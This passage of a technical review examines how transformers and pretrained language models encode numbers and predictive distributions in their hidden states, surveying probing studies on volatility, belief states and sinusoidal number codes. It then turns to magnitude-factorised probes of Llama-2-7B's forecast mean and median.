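In a third experiment, each series contained points from one of 784 possible rectangles, and the target was the probability of each rectangle. The probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time with 50 points on an evenly spaced grid, but only 66% of the time with 20 points on an uneven one. Even in these simple settings, accuracy depended strongly on how difficult the inference was.

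### Volatility as the mean of the target

*Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility* (Huang and Wang, 2026) studies a task in which the loss rewards an estimate of the variance. The paper simulates the returns of six assets, drawing each return from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a slowly changing variance. A one-layer transformer receives 21 past returns for each asset and predicts the square of the next one. Since the returns have a mean of zero, the variance is the mean of the squared return that the model predicts. The experiment therefore does not test whether the model's internal state encodes the spread around that prediction.

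The researchers trained linear probes to recover the logarithm of the variance from the model's hidden state. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in a target that a prediction explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They calculated the same score for the weighted sum that the model's output layer computes from the hidden state. With a likelihood-based loss, which scores how probable the actual return was under the predicted variance, the probe reached 0.91 and the output layer 0.90. With squared error, the probe still reached 0.88 but the output layer only 0.75, so the hidden state contained information about volatility that the model's forecasts did not fully use.

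To see whether this mattered, Huang and Wang replaced the output layer of the models trained on squared error with the probe. The transformer's average absolute error fell by 5.3% for a volatility cycle of 30 steps and by 0.7% for one of 365 steps. Squared error changed little, ranging from 1.4% worse to 0.5% better. The drop in absolute error is hard to interpret because squared returns are very skewed, with a median less than half their mean for a given volatility. A readout can therefore reduce absolute error just by forecasting lower values, without using any additional information.

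For slow cycles, nearly all the information about volatility appeared in the first two steps of the network. The model turns the 21 returns into a vector of 64 weighted sums and then divides this vector by its length. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.89 after both steps, but about zero with either step alone. Weighted sums alone fail because positive and negative returns are equally likely, so large returns push a sum up as often as down. Dividing the raw returns by the length of their vector removes their scale, and with it the information about volatility.

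The combination can work if the first step also adds a constant, although the paper's formula doesn't show one. Without a constant, doubling every return would leave the result unchanged. The constant keeps the vector close to a fixed direction when returns are small, and large returns turn it away from that direction, so the volatility can be read from where the vector points.

Huang and Wang also removed the hidden state's component along the probe's direction, one stage at a time. Removing it right after the division caused the largest loss of information in later stages and the largest rise in forecast error. Removing it after the attention or feed-forward step barely affected the forecasts. The early signal evidently contributes to the forecast, but the direction a probe finds in the final state may not be the one the output layer uses.

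In one control, the volatility cycle was as long as the input window. The probe's R² stayed near zero until the model added the vector that identifies each asset, then jumped to about 1. Huang and Wang explain that volatility repeats so regularly in this setting that a model can memorise it. The probe could then recover the volatility from the asset's identity, without any information from the returns.

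Decoding also depended on how long changes in volatility lasted. In a separate comparison, R² was 0.87 when a change faded by about 0.001% per step, and 0.29 when it faded by 0.01%. A plain feed-forward network without attention got almost the same two scores, so the data probably limits how well volatility can be decoded. Volatility varies over a narrower range when changes fade faster, and 21 noisy returns may contain little information about it. An optimal filter's score would settle this, but the paper does not report one.

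### From two numbers to a full distribution

Other experiments train a model to output the whole distribution of a number in one step, so the model has to compute the spread. In a regression task from Agarwal and colleagues, the output is a weighted sum of three inputs plus noise, with new weights for every sequence. The transformer sees six examples and a seventh input, then assigns probabilities to 41 bins between −5 and 5. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, a normal distribution whose width depends on the examples.

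The transformer's distribution differed from the exact one by 0.034 nats on average, while a feed-forward network of the same size was off by 0.22 nats. For comparison, a normal distribution with the right width has an error of 0.034 nats if its centre is off by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and 0.22 nats if it is off by about two thirds. The transformer was close, but much less exact than on discrete tasks such as a hidden Markov model, where its error was about 0.0001 nats. These errors were measured on the output, so they are only indirect evidence that the hidden state distinguishes prompts that call for different centres or widths.

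Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, worked out one way in which a transformer could do this. They studied Gaussian process regression, which predicts the value at a new point from known values at similar points. In their construction, each attention layer performs one step of an iterative calculation:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (similarity-weighted sum of remaining errors − noise variance × old estimate)

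If the "errors" are the gaps between the known values and the current estimates, the calculation converges on the predictive mean. If the model replaces the known values with the similarities between the known points and the new one, the same calculation gives how much the known points reduce the variance. Every layer performs both calculations in parallel, and their error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. At the end, the vector at the new point contains only the mean μ and the variance τ.

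A small feed-forward network then turns these two numbers into a score for each bin. For a bin centred on b, the score is

score(b) = b·μ/τ − b²/(2τ)

With a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the bins centred on 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 1.5, 2 and 1.5. Softmax makes probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scores, so each outer bin is 61% as probable as the middle one, the same ratio as the heights of the normal curve at those points. A hidden state that holds only a mean and a variance is therefore enough to produce a full histogram, provided the distribution is normal.

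In simulations, Kang and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 bins, and the output came closer to the exact distribution as they added layers or bins. They also tested prompts with more or fewer examples than in training. Networks whose attention weights were normalised to sum to one, as in ordinary transformers, stayed accurate on these prompts, while the error of the others rose sharply.

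Because the trained networks kept much of the structure of the construction, including which weights had to be zero, their success doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would discover the same algorithm. Kang and colleagues describe their theorems as existence results, which don't establish what standard training finds.

### The model's own posterior

Comparing a model with the exact answer assumes that the model has learned the prior the experimenter intended. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, instead estimate the prior and posterior a model has learned, using only the numbers it generates. They call a transformer "Bayes-filtered" if it was trained on sequences from randomly drawn tasks, such as coins with different biases.

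Suppose such a model is given 32 coin tosses, five of them heads. The researchers let it generate a long continuation, calculate the share of heads in the whole sequence, and repeat this many times. Each share is approximately one draw from the model's posterior distribution for the coin's bias. When every bias was equally likely in training, the draws closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. With an empty prompt, the same method recovered the prior.

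Comparing only average predictions can miss differences between predictive distributions. In one of the paper's examples, two priors lead to posteriors with the same mean after one observation. For a certain new input, both predict the same average output, but one predictive distribution has a single peak and the other has two.

The method also shows that the prior a model learns can depend on how varied its training was. Aswadi and colleagues trained regression models on a limited set of tasks, each with its own weights. A model trained on only eight tasks behaved as if those eight were the only possibilities. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved towards the posterior implied by the full, continuous range of weights. The "exact answer" can therefore differ between two models with the same architecture and kind of task if they were trained on different numbers of tasks.

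When the researchers gave the eight-task model a prompt from an unfamiliar task, the posterior they recovered matched neither of these answers. They suggest that the model may really depart from both, or that the conditions their method requires may not hold, but they cannot tell which. They also say it is unknown whether the method transfers to large language models.

Probing has the same problem. If a probe's output disagrees with the exact posterior, the model's hidden state may lack a summary of the model's distribution, or it may accurately summarize a distribution that is wrong. Nobody knows a pretrained language model's prior, so it makes sense that Piskorz and colleagues compared probes with the model's own samples, even though samples are noisy.

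### Belief states

The experiments described so far mostly concern information about the next item. For a number written in digits, the harder question is whether the state also distinguishes cases that have the same next-token distribution but different continuations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this with hidden Markov models. (The residual stream is another name for the hidden states as they pass through the layers.)

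One of their simplest processes repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "01" knows that the next token is the random bit. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the cycle's fixed 0 or its fixed 1. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second.

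The belief state consists of the observer's probabilities for the three regimes in the cycle. After each token, the observer updates them with Bayes' rule. For each possible next regime, the observer multiplies the probability of each current regime by the chance that it emits this token and moves to that next regime, then adds the results. The observer then rescales the totals so that they sum to one. The belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one regime.

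Shai and colleagues first trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three regimes and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal in the triangle. They used linear regression to find a two-dimensional projection of the 64-entry final hidden state that reproduced this fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the regression.

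In Mess3, though, different belief states also lead to different next-token predictions. The second process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. A regression could recover the belief states from all layers at a position together, but not from the final hidden state or any other single layer.

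To check whether the recovered belief states reflected more than the next-token prediction, Shai and colleagues measured the distances between them. Distances between the true belief states explained these much better (R² of 0.95) than distances between next-token predictions did (0.31), so the model had kept distinctions that it did not yet need for predicting the next token. However, concatenating the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier to obtain.

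This is the closest parallel in small models to a number with several digits. The information about later tokens was present at the current position, but not in the layer from which the model computes the next token. A probe of only the last layer's state at the comma could therefore miss a summary in earlier layers.

A failed linear probe is not conclusive either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Their own models learned a linear representation, although the task did not require one. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the models use these representations, but later intervention experiments did.

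### A hidden variable in ordinary text

These processes had three to five regimes and two or three tokens, and the model had nothing else to learn. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added one artificial variable to text that was otherwise as complex as usual. Jerpelea generated the text with Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained language model, and at each token pushed the model's hidden states along one of eight directions, which slightly changed its choice of words. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many separate features.

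The eight directions formed a ring. At each token, the text had a 95% chance of keeping its current direction and a 2.5% chance of moving to each neighbour, so a direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea could compute the exact belief state at every token from these rules and Gemma's word probabilities under each direction. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on about 102 million tokens of this text, without giving it any information about the directions.

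A linear probe on the best layer of this student model reached an R² of 0.49 for the exact belief state. Its top choice matched the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the exact calculation.

Two control models help explain this result. The first was trained on unmodified Gemma text. Its R² was low, but it identified the active direction more often than chance, presumably because the eight features also occur in ordinary text. The second was trained on text with the same eight directions, but the active direction could switch to any of the other seven. On the ring-based text, it reached an R² of 0.41 and identified the active direction 52% of the time.

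Most of the student's score therefore comes from recognising the active direction from recent words, and only the remaining 0.08 can be due to knowledge of the ring. Jerpelea tested this by looking only at tokens before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help, and found that the two models performed equally well. A belief state combines new evidence with expectations about what usually follows, and those expectations account for little of the result.

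The ring did appear in the student's hidden states. When Jerpelea averaged them for each direction, the eight averages formed a circle in the right order. This might have happened only because states shortly after a switch still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the circle disappeared from the two main axes of variation.

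A targeted search still found a plane with a circle that explained 38% of the variation between the averages. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, but it ranked near the middle in both controls. Jerpelea notes that this evidence is correlational.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these transformers learned from a single kind of data, so a summary of the distribution was the main thing worth storing. A pretrained language model uses the same weights for code, prose and many other kinds of text. Jerpelea's student model gives some idea of the effect, since its planted variable was one of many influences on the text and the probe recovered only about half of the variation in the belief state.

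These small models also receive numbers in a different form from language models. Zhang and colleagues, like Huang and Wang, multiplied a learned vector by each number and gave the network the result. Averaging these vectors also averages the numbers, so a running mean is easy to compute. A language model receives 12.3 as a string of tokens and has to combine them into a value before it can average that value with others.

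A third difference is that the small models produce a single guess or a full histogram in one step, whereas a model that writes digits can leave part of the calculation until later. Such a model may still prepare for later tokens, as the one trained on Shai and colleagues' second process did, but that model had to, because the third bit depends on both earlier ones and the model must keep track of where it is in the cycle.

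In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) removed the first two differences by giving number series as ordinary text to Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained language model. Each series consisted of whole numbers from 0 to 999 drawn from a normal distribution. After roughly 100 numbers, the model's next-token probabilities closely matched the true distribution. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to identify a series' mean from nine possible values between 300 and 700. It was right 87% of the time using the model's first layer and 99% using the last, compared with 11% for guessing.

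The states for different means lay along a smooth curve, and those for standard deviations from 20 to 200 lay along another. Because the curve for means bends, a probe that separated series with means of 300 and 350 became less accurate on pairs further along that curve. A single linear probe for the mean may therefore work well in one range and poorly in another.

The output also tracked changes in the series. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the centre of the model's distribution moved quickly. Its spread widened, then took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value. The model was therefore temporarily less certain, as expected after a sudden change.

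However, Llama-3.2-1B has a separate token for every number in this range. Sarfati and colleagues thus show that a pretrained model can infer a mean and a spread from text and encode them when its next token depends on both. They do not test whether it would do so before writing the first of several digits.

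## How pretrained models represent single numbers

To store the mean of a distribution, a model needs a way to encode a number in a hidden state. The simplest code would be a single direction along which the state moves further as the number grows. Researchers have found something like this in pretrained models, but they have also found codes that place numbers around circles. A probe that assumes the wrong type of code can miss a number that the hidden state encodes.

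### Sinusoidal codes

A sinusoidal code places a number on several circles, like the hands of a clock. On a circle with period T, the number n sits n/T of a turn from the start, and the model stores that position as a cosine and a sine. With periods of 10 and 100, the code for 37 is as follows:

- Period 10: 3.7 turns, which ends at 252°, with a cosine of −0.31 and a sine of −0.95.
- Period 100: 0.37 of a turn, or 133.2°, with a cosine of −0.68 and a sine of 0.73.

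The first circle gives only the last digit, since 7, 17 and 27 are also at 252°. The second circle separates all the numbers below 100, but neighbours are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise turns 37 into 38. The two circles together tolerate more noise. If the second is off by 4° and points to 38, the first still gives 7 as the last digit, and the nearest number ending in 7 is 37. However, 137 has the same code as 37, so larger numbers need a longer period or a separate component for size.

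*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2-XL, an older model, uses slow waves to get the rough size of a sum and fast waves to get its last digit. The researchers fine-tuned the model to add numbers up to 260, then used a Fourier transform to split its scores for all possible answers into waves. Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, along with slow waves that favoured numbers of roughly the right size. Filtering the fast waves out of the model's layers cut its accuracy from 99.7% to 27.1%, and filtering out the slow ones cut it to 5.9%. Without slow waves in the feed-forward steps, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention steps, it was off by less than 6.

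A visible wave is weak evidence by itself that a model's vectors separate numbers by their last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in the raw frequencies of numbers in text, which involve no model. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text, and tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit from each model's number vectors. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the transformer and about 0 on the LSTM, although the LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10. The LSTM's vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied too much in other ways for the probe to separate the digits.

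### Digits, logarithms and helices

In a digit-by-digit code, each digit has its own circle. The circle for the last digit is the same as the period-10 circle, but the tens circle depends only on the tens digit, so 31 and 37 share a point on it. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) tested this code on numbers up to 2,000. Its probes recovered every digit of unseen numbers 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B, on average across all but the earliest layers. A probe that put the whole value on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. Mistral reads one digit per token and Llama up to three, so the digit code doesn't depend on a one-digit tokenizer.

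Llama's mistakes also suggest that it represents numbers digit by digit. When it added several numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. Levy and Geva also moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. When they asked the model to add zero to the altered number, it gave exactly the intended answer 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance, and came close about half the time. The model therefore uses the digit code to some extent, but Levy and Geva note that it may also hold other representations of the number, or that some information may have been passed on before they intervened.

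Other studies support a code based on size. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) recovered values with linear probes. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that these probes estimate the logarithm of the value, and that the estimates correlate with it but are rarely exact. In a logarithmic code, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200.

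*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama's best layers, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. But the choice of numbers favours this result. From 10 upwards, every number except 15 ends in zero, so if the model placed numbers on a circle with period 10, nearly all of these would share the same point and the test could hardly detect the circle.

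Cacioli also shifted hidden states along the logarithmic direction while Llama compared two quantities. At layer 5, this affected the answers about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. The model may therefore not use a number at the layer where that number is easiest to read.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the representation of a number as a combination of a straight line and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. As the number grows, its representation moves along the line and around the circles, tracing a helix. The representation consists of nine quantities, one for the line and two for each circle.

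To test the helix formula, they gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the hidden state at that number with the one the formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The model's real hidden state for the right number raised the score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. On three of six tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose compression to nine quantities, so it probably leaves out part of how the model represents numbers.

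These findings are compatible because a hidden state can contain both a period-10 circle for the last digit and a line or curve for size, and each type of probe can recover the part it was designed for.

### Near-perfect decoding across models

Many models have a single input vector for each whole number from 0 to 999. A probe for these vectors can't learn from several examples of 42, so it must recognise numbers not in its training data. Kadlčík and colleagues solved this problem with a probe that compares each vector with a fixed set of waves. The height of every wave at 42 is known in advance, so the probe can identify 42 without training on it.

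This probe was nearly perfect on almost all the models tested, which came from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. It beat probes that assumed a linear, logarithmic or binary code. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on the real vectors in shuffled order, so its success came from the models' vectors. The code also seems to affect calculation. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread four numbers, and adjusting the vectors for these numbers to fit the waves reduced the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%.

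The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose vectors show little wave pattern. The probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. So a model can do arithmetic without this code, and a failed sinusoidal probe doesn't show that the number is missing from the vectors.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared how different models from the same three families encode numbers. The distances between number vectors matched more closely across models than the distances between vectors for other tokens, and the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model. The researchers chose 63 because it was the longest list with perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little, but other tokens did not show the same pattern. "Universal" is too strong, because the study excluded models with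 more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B.

They then probed hidden states at numbers in recipes, medical codes, word problems and other text. The best probes were over 90% accurate in most cases, and most failures were in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on one middle layer also worked well on the other middle layers, so these layers encode numbers in nearly the same way. The evidence that different models share an encoding is less direct, because it consists of similar distances and frequencies.

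The hidden state at the end of a long number also encodes some of the number's earlier tokens, so one state can hold several parts of a number at once. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe recovered the preceding three-digit token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell to nearly zero for the fifth token back. These tokens were already in the model's input, whereas at the comma before an answer, the model has not yet generated the answer's tokens.

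### Encoded values and written answers

A model's hidden state can encode a number that its answer does not reflect. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They first trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number from the hidden state at its last token. The median error in Mistral-7B's best layer was 2.3%, which is too large to rank 570 and 580 reliably, since they differ by only 1.8%. The error rose to 19% on numbers from scientific papers, and a probe trained on ordinary decimals transferred poorly to scientific notation, so part of the accuracy came from the uniform prompts.

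A second probe predicted which number was larger from the state at the end of the question. Its accuracy was over 95% in the upper layers, a later point than the one at which the size of each number became readable. The models' written answers were much worse until the researchers fine-tuned them on the task:

| Model | Probe | Written answer | Written answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
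| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% |

The comparison between the first two columns is uneven because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while the model saw one worked example in its prompt. Llama-2-7B chose whichever position had held the answer in that example, regardless of the values. Fine-tuning on the same 8,000 questions closed most of the gap, so the model's errors may have come more from not having learned the task than from lacking access to the numbers. A linear probe could also do the comparison itself by subtracting one encoded logarithm from the other. But in four of the seven open models, the probe was much more accurate on close pairs than a probe for the ratio of the two numbers, which suggests that those models had made the comparison.

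In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied a case closer to the comma before an answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and probed the state at the equals sign, just before the answer. Gemma writes one digit per token, and the probes predicted only the first digit of the answer. In the last few layers, their accuracy was about 92% for the digit the model was about to write and more than 90% for the first digit of the correct sum. The model was wrong on half of these sums, so the same state often contained information about two different answers.

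The probes might have done the addition themselves. To check, Sun and colleagues probed layer 5, where they could read each digit of the two input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes at that layer could not recover the sum, which became readable only in much deeper layers. This suggests that the model's own computation supplied most of the information. They conclude that the state probably contains partial, noisy information about the correct answer, which the probe learns to refine.

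Probes trained to detect errors were accurate over 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time on sums inside word problems, without retraining. In multiplication, Štefánik and colleagues could recover the correct product from at least one layer of Llama 3.2 3B in 26% of the cases where the model's written answer was wrong. This figure is somewhat inflated because it counts a success at any layer.

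### Three ways to encode a distribution

In all these experiments, the number was either in the prompt or the single correct answer to a calculation. A forecast has many possible values, and a model could store them in at least three ways: as a centre and a width, as a weighted blend of the codes for the candidates, or only as next-token probabilities. No study seems to have compared the three, so the predictions here are this report's own, based on how the codes work. The earlier example of two models that write one digit per token shows where the three options differ. Model A answers 49 or 50 with equal probability, and model B answers 40 or 59 with equal probability.

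If the state stores only a centre and a width, both models encode 49.5 as the centre, and a separate component holds the standard deviation, which is much larger for B. A simple probe could read both quantities and tell the models apart. But it could not reveal that B never answers with a number near 49.5, because every distribution with the same centre and width would produce the same state. A probe for the 25% quantile would do no better than a formula that uses only the centre and width.

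In a weighted blend, the state is the average of the candidates' codes, weighted by their probabilities. Two theoretical papers, *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) and *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), provide a precedent. Both study models that search a graph using continuous vectors instead of words, and in both, a single vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for all the points the search has reached. Neither paper deals with distributions over numbers.

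A linear probe could read the mean from a blend if the code for single numbers has a component proportional to the value. If the component is instead proportional to the logarithm of the value, the probe would return the geometric mean, which is 48.6 for B.

A wider spread would bring the average of the points closer to the centre of the circle. On a circle of radius 1 with period 100, the points for 49 and 50 nearly coincide, so their average is almost exactly 1 from the centre. The points for 40 and 59 are 68° apart, and their average is only 0.83 from the centre. Both averages point towards 49.5. To measure the spread, a probe has to calculate the distance from a cosine and a sine. This calculation is nonlinear, so a small neural network should do better than a linear probe.

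This would fail with a purely digit-by-digit code. In both models, the tens circle would hold an equal mix of 4 and 5, and the units circle an equal mix of 0 and 9. The blends would be identical because averaging each digit separately loses the information about which digits go together.

If the hidden state holds only next-token probabilities, it is the same for A and B, so no probe can tell them apart. On ordinary prompts, a probe for the median or the spread could then do no better than a predictor given only those probabilities. Sun and colleagues found two answers in Gemma's hidden state, but the digit they decoded was the next token, so their result fits this possibility as well as it fits a blend. Evidence for a blend would have to come from the later digits of answers the model does not write.

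## Reading the mean and median of the next number from hidden states

Piskorz and colleagues trained probes to predict the size of the whole next number in a time series, which is harder than predicting only the next digit. The probes took as input the hidden states at the comma before the number, so they had to account for digits that the model writes only several tokens later.

### From a series to a training example

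The study turns each series into one training example in five steps:

1. Write the series as text, with a comma after every value, and run Llama-2-7B on it once.
2. Take the hidden state at the last comma from each of the last 8 of the model's 32 layers, and join the 8 vectors end to end. With 4,096 entries each, they form a single vector of 32,768 entries.
3. Let the model continue the series once greedily and 100 times by sampling.
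4. Compute the mean and the median of the 100 samples.
5. Store the long vector together with the greedy prediction, the mean and the median.

A separate probe then learns to predict each of the three targets from the vector. For Llama-2-7B, the researchers allowed only digits, the decimal point and plus or minus signs during generation, so the samples reflect the model's probabilities when it has to write a number. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged, but also used a top-p cutoff, which removes unlikely digits.

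Gruver and colleagues rescale a series before they convert it to text, so that most values fall below 1. Piskorz and colleagues leave the values unchanged, because a model may have learned something about the quantity being measured, and rescaling could hide what that quantity is. For example, a series around 37 might be body temperatures. As a result, the targets range from thousandths to thousands.

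### The synthetic series

The series come from seven functions: a sine wave, a sine wave on a slow upward trend, a ripple that dies away, a sine wave whose swings grow with distance from the middle, a beat pattern, a short pulse, and random noise. The researchers evaluated each function at 120 points and at several speeds. They added normally distributed noise with a variance of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, then stretched and shifted the curve by random amounts. The largest noise level has a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with a height of 1 for the plain sine wave, so some series are almost perfectly predictable and others are not.

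They cut ten excerpts from each curve at each of 12 lengths, from 3 to 40 values. They did this for four ranges of values: −1 to 1, −10 to 10, −1,000 to 1,000 and −10,000 to 10,000. Numbers in the series generated for the narrowest range have four decimal places, and those for the widest have one. Each range started with 33,600 excerpts.

The researchers dropped every series where any of the 100 samples was not a valid number. They pooled the remaining series from all four ranges and drew a new set for each range from the pool. To balance small and large answers, they sorted the series into eight bins by the size of the model's median answer, on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 10,000, and kept at most 12,000 per bin. Finally, they removed every series whose mean, median or greedy prediction fell outside its set's range. The set for a wide range can therefore include series generated for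 a narrower one. The four sets contain about 18,000, 30,000, 48,000 and 60,000 series, and a combined set contains about 66,000. They used 80% of each set for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

The last filter makes the mean easier to predict than it would be in ordinary use. If one sample out of 100 is 150 in a series that stays between −1 and 1, the mean moves by about 1.5, and the filter usually removes the series from the set for that range. The means of such series are the hardest to predict from the input.

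The random split also makes the test easier. Each range has 33,600 excerpts, which works out to 120 from each of 280 curves, and excerpts from the same curve often overlap. A test excerpt of 20 values can end at the same point as a training excerpt of 30. The test therefore measures how well a probe handles new excerpts from curves it has partly seen, and errors on new curves could be higher. The researchers tested only the quantile probes on unfamiliar real-world series.

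### Splitting a number into a power of ten and a scaled value

When targets differ this much in size, the largest numbers would dominate the squared error of a probe trained on raw values. A 10% error on 5,000 is 500, which adds 250,000 to the loss, while a 10% error on 0.5 adds 0.0025. Training would therefore do little to improve predictions of small numbers.

Taking logarithms is the usual remedy, but Piskorz and colleagues reject it because, they say, it also prioritises the largest values. That seems wrong. On a logarithmic scale, confusing 0.001 with 0.01 is as large an error as confusing 1,000 with 10,000, so if anything, tiny values get too much weight. A logarithm is also undefined for zero and negative numbers, which are common in these series. Logarithms work better for positive numbers already in the prompt, such as those Yuchi and colleagues decoded.

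The alternative in this study is a "magnitude-factorised" probe, which has two parts. The first is a classifier that predicts the order of magnitude of the target y, defined as

m(y) = ⌊log₁₀|y|⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, so 473.2 has an order of magnitude of 2 (hundreds) and 0.04 has −2 (hundredths). The second part is a regressor that predicts the scaled value y / 10^m(y), which is 4.732 for 473.2 and 4 for 0.04. Scaled values always have an absolute value between 1 and 10, so large and small targets count equally. The regressor also predicts the sign, because the classifier ignores it. Each part is a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

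The regressor takes the long vector and a candidate power of ten as input, and outputs a scaled value for that candidate. The researchers first train the classifier with the standard classification loss, then freeze it and train the regressor with squared error on the scaled value. They found that this worked better than training both at once.

To make a prediction, the probe takes the three most probable powers of ten, multiplies each by its scaled value, and adds up the results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the target is 473.2, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to hundreds and 0.1 to thousands. If the regressor's outputs are 4.7 for hundreds and 1.0 for thousands, the prediction is

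0.9 × 4.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 1.0 × 1,000 = 423 + 100 = 523

The classifier gave the most probability to the right power of ten and the regressor was off by less than 1%, yet the answer is about 50 too high. Using only the candidate in the hundreds would have given 470. A little uncertainty about the magnitude can therefore cause a larger error than a mistake in the digits. The effect is smaller near a boundary between powers of ten. For a target of 990, the two candidates might be 990 and 1,000, so any average of them is close to the target.

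In the example, the regressor's output for thousands was 1.0, the lowest value that fits, but nothing in the training ensures such a sensible output. According to the published formula, the regressor's loss for each series involves only the power of ten that the classifier ranks first, and the target is always the value scaled by its true power of ten. If the classifier wrongly ranks thousands first for 473.2, training pushes the output for thousands towards 4.732, which means a prediction of 4,732. An output of 0.473 would have corrected the mistake. If the classifier ranks hundreds first, the output for thousands gets no training from that series. If that output had been 4.7 in the example, the prediction would have been 893.

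In 2024, Zhu, Dai and Sui used linear probes to estimate the values of numbers. Piskorz and colleagues overlook this work when they describe earlier probes as limited to binary or categorical properties. The probes of Piskorz and colleagues are new in that they estimate a statistic of many numbers that the model has not written.

### Accuracy on the model's own mean and median

On the combined set, the classifier found the right order of magnitude for more than 90% of series, whether the target was the mean, the median or the greedy prediction. The study gives no baseline for this figure. Some of the task is easy, because guessing the order of magnitude of the last value in the series would often be right, and the number of decimal places in the text reveals which of the four ranges the series was generated for.

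The results for the range from −1 to 1 are more informative because they come with baselines. The three baselines use the average of the series, the last value of the series, and the average of all the training data as predictions for each target. The figures are mean squared errors.

| Target | Probe | Series average | Last value | Training average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.256 |
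| Median | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.087 | 0.260 |
| Greedy prediction | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.273 |

Predicting the training average for every input gives an error roughly equal to the variance of the target, so the probe explains about 98% of the variation in the model's mean. But averaging the input explains 86%, so it is fairer to say that the probe removes about five sixths of the error left by the best simple baseline.

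An error of 0.006 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.08. If the model's mean is 0.4732, the probe's answer would typically lie between 0.40 and 0.55. The probe therefore recovers roughly the first of the four decimal places. This is much finer than an order of magnitude, and Piskorz and colleagues call it "fine-grained" information.

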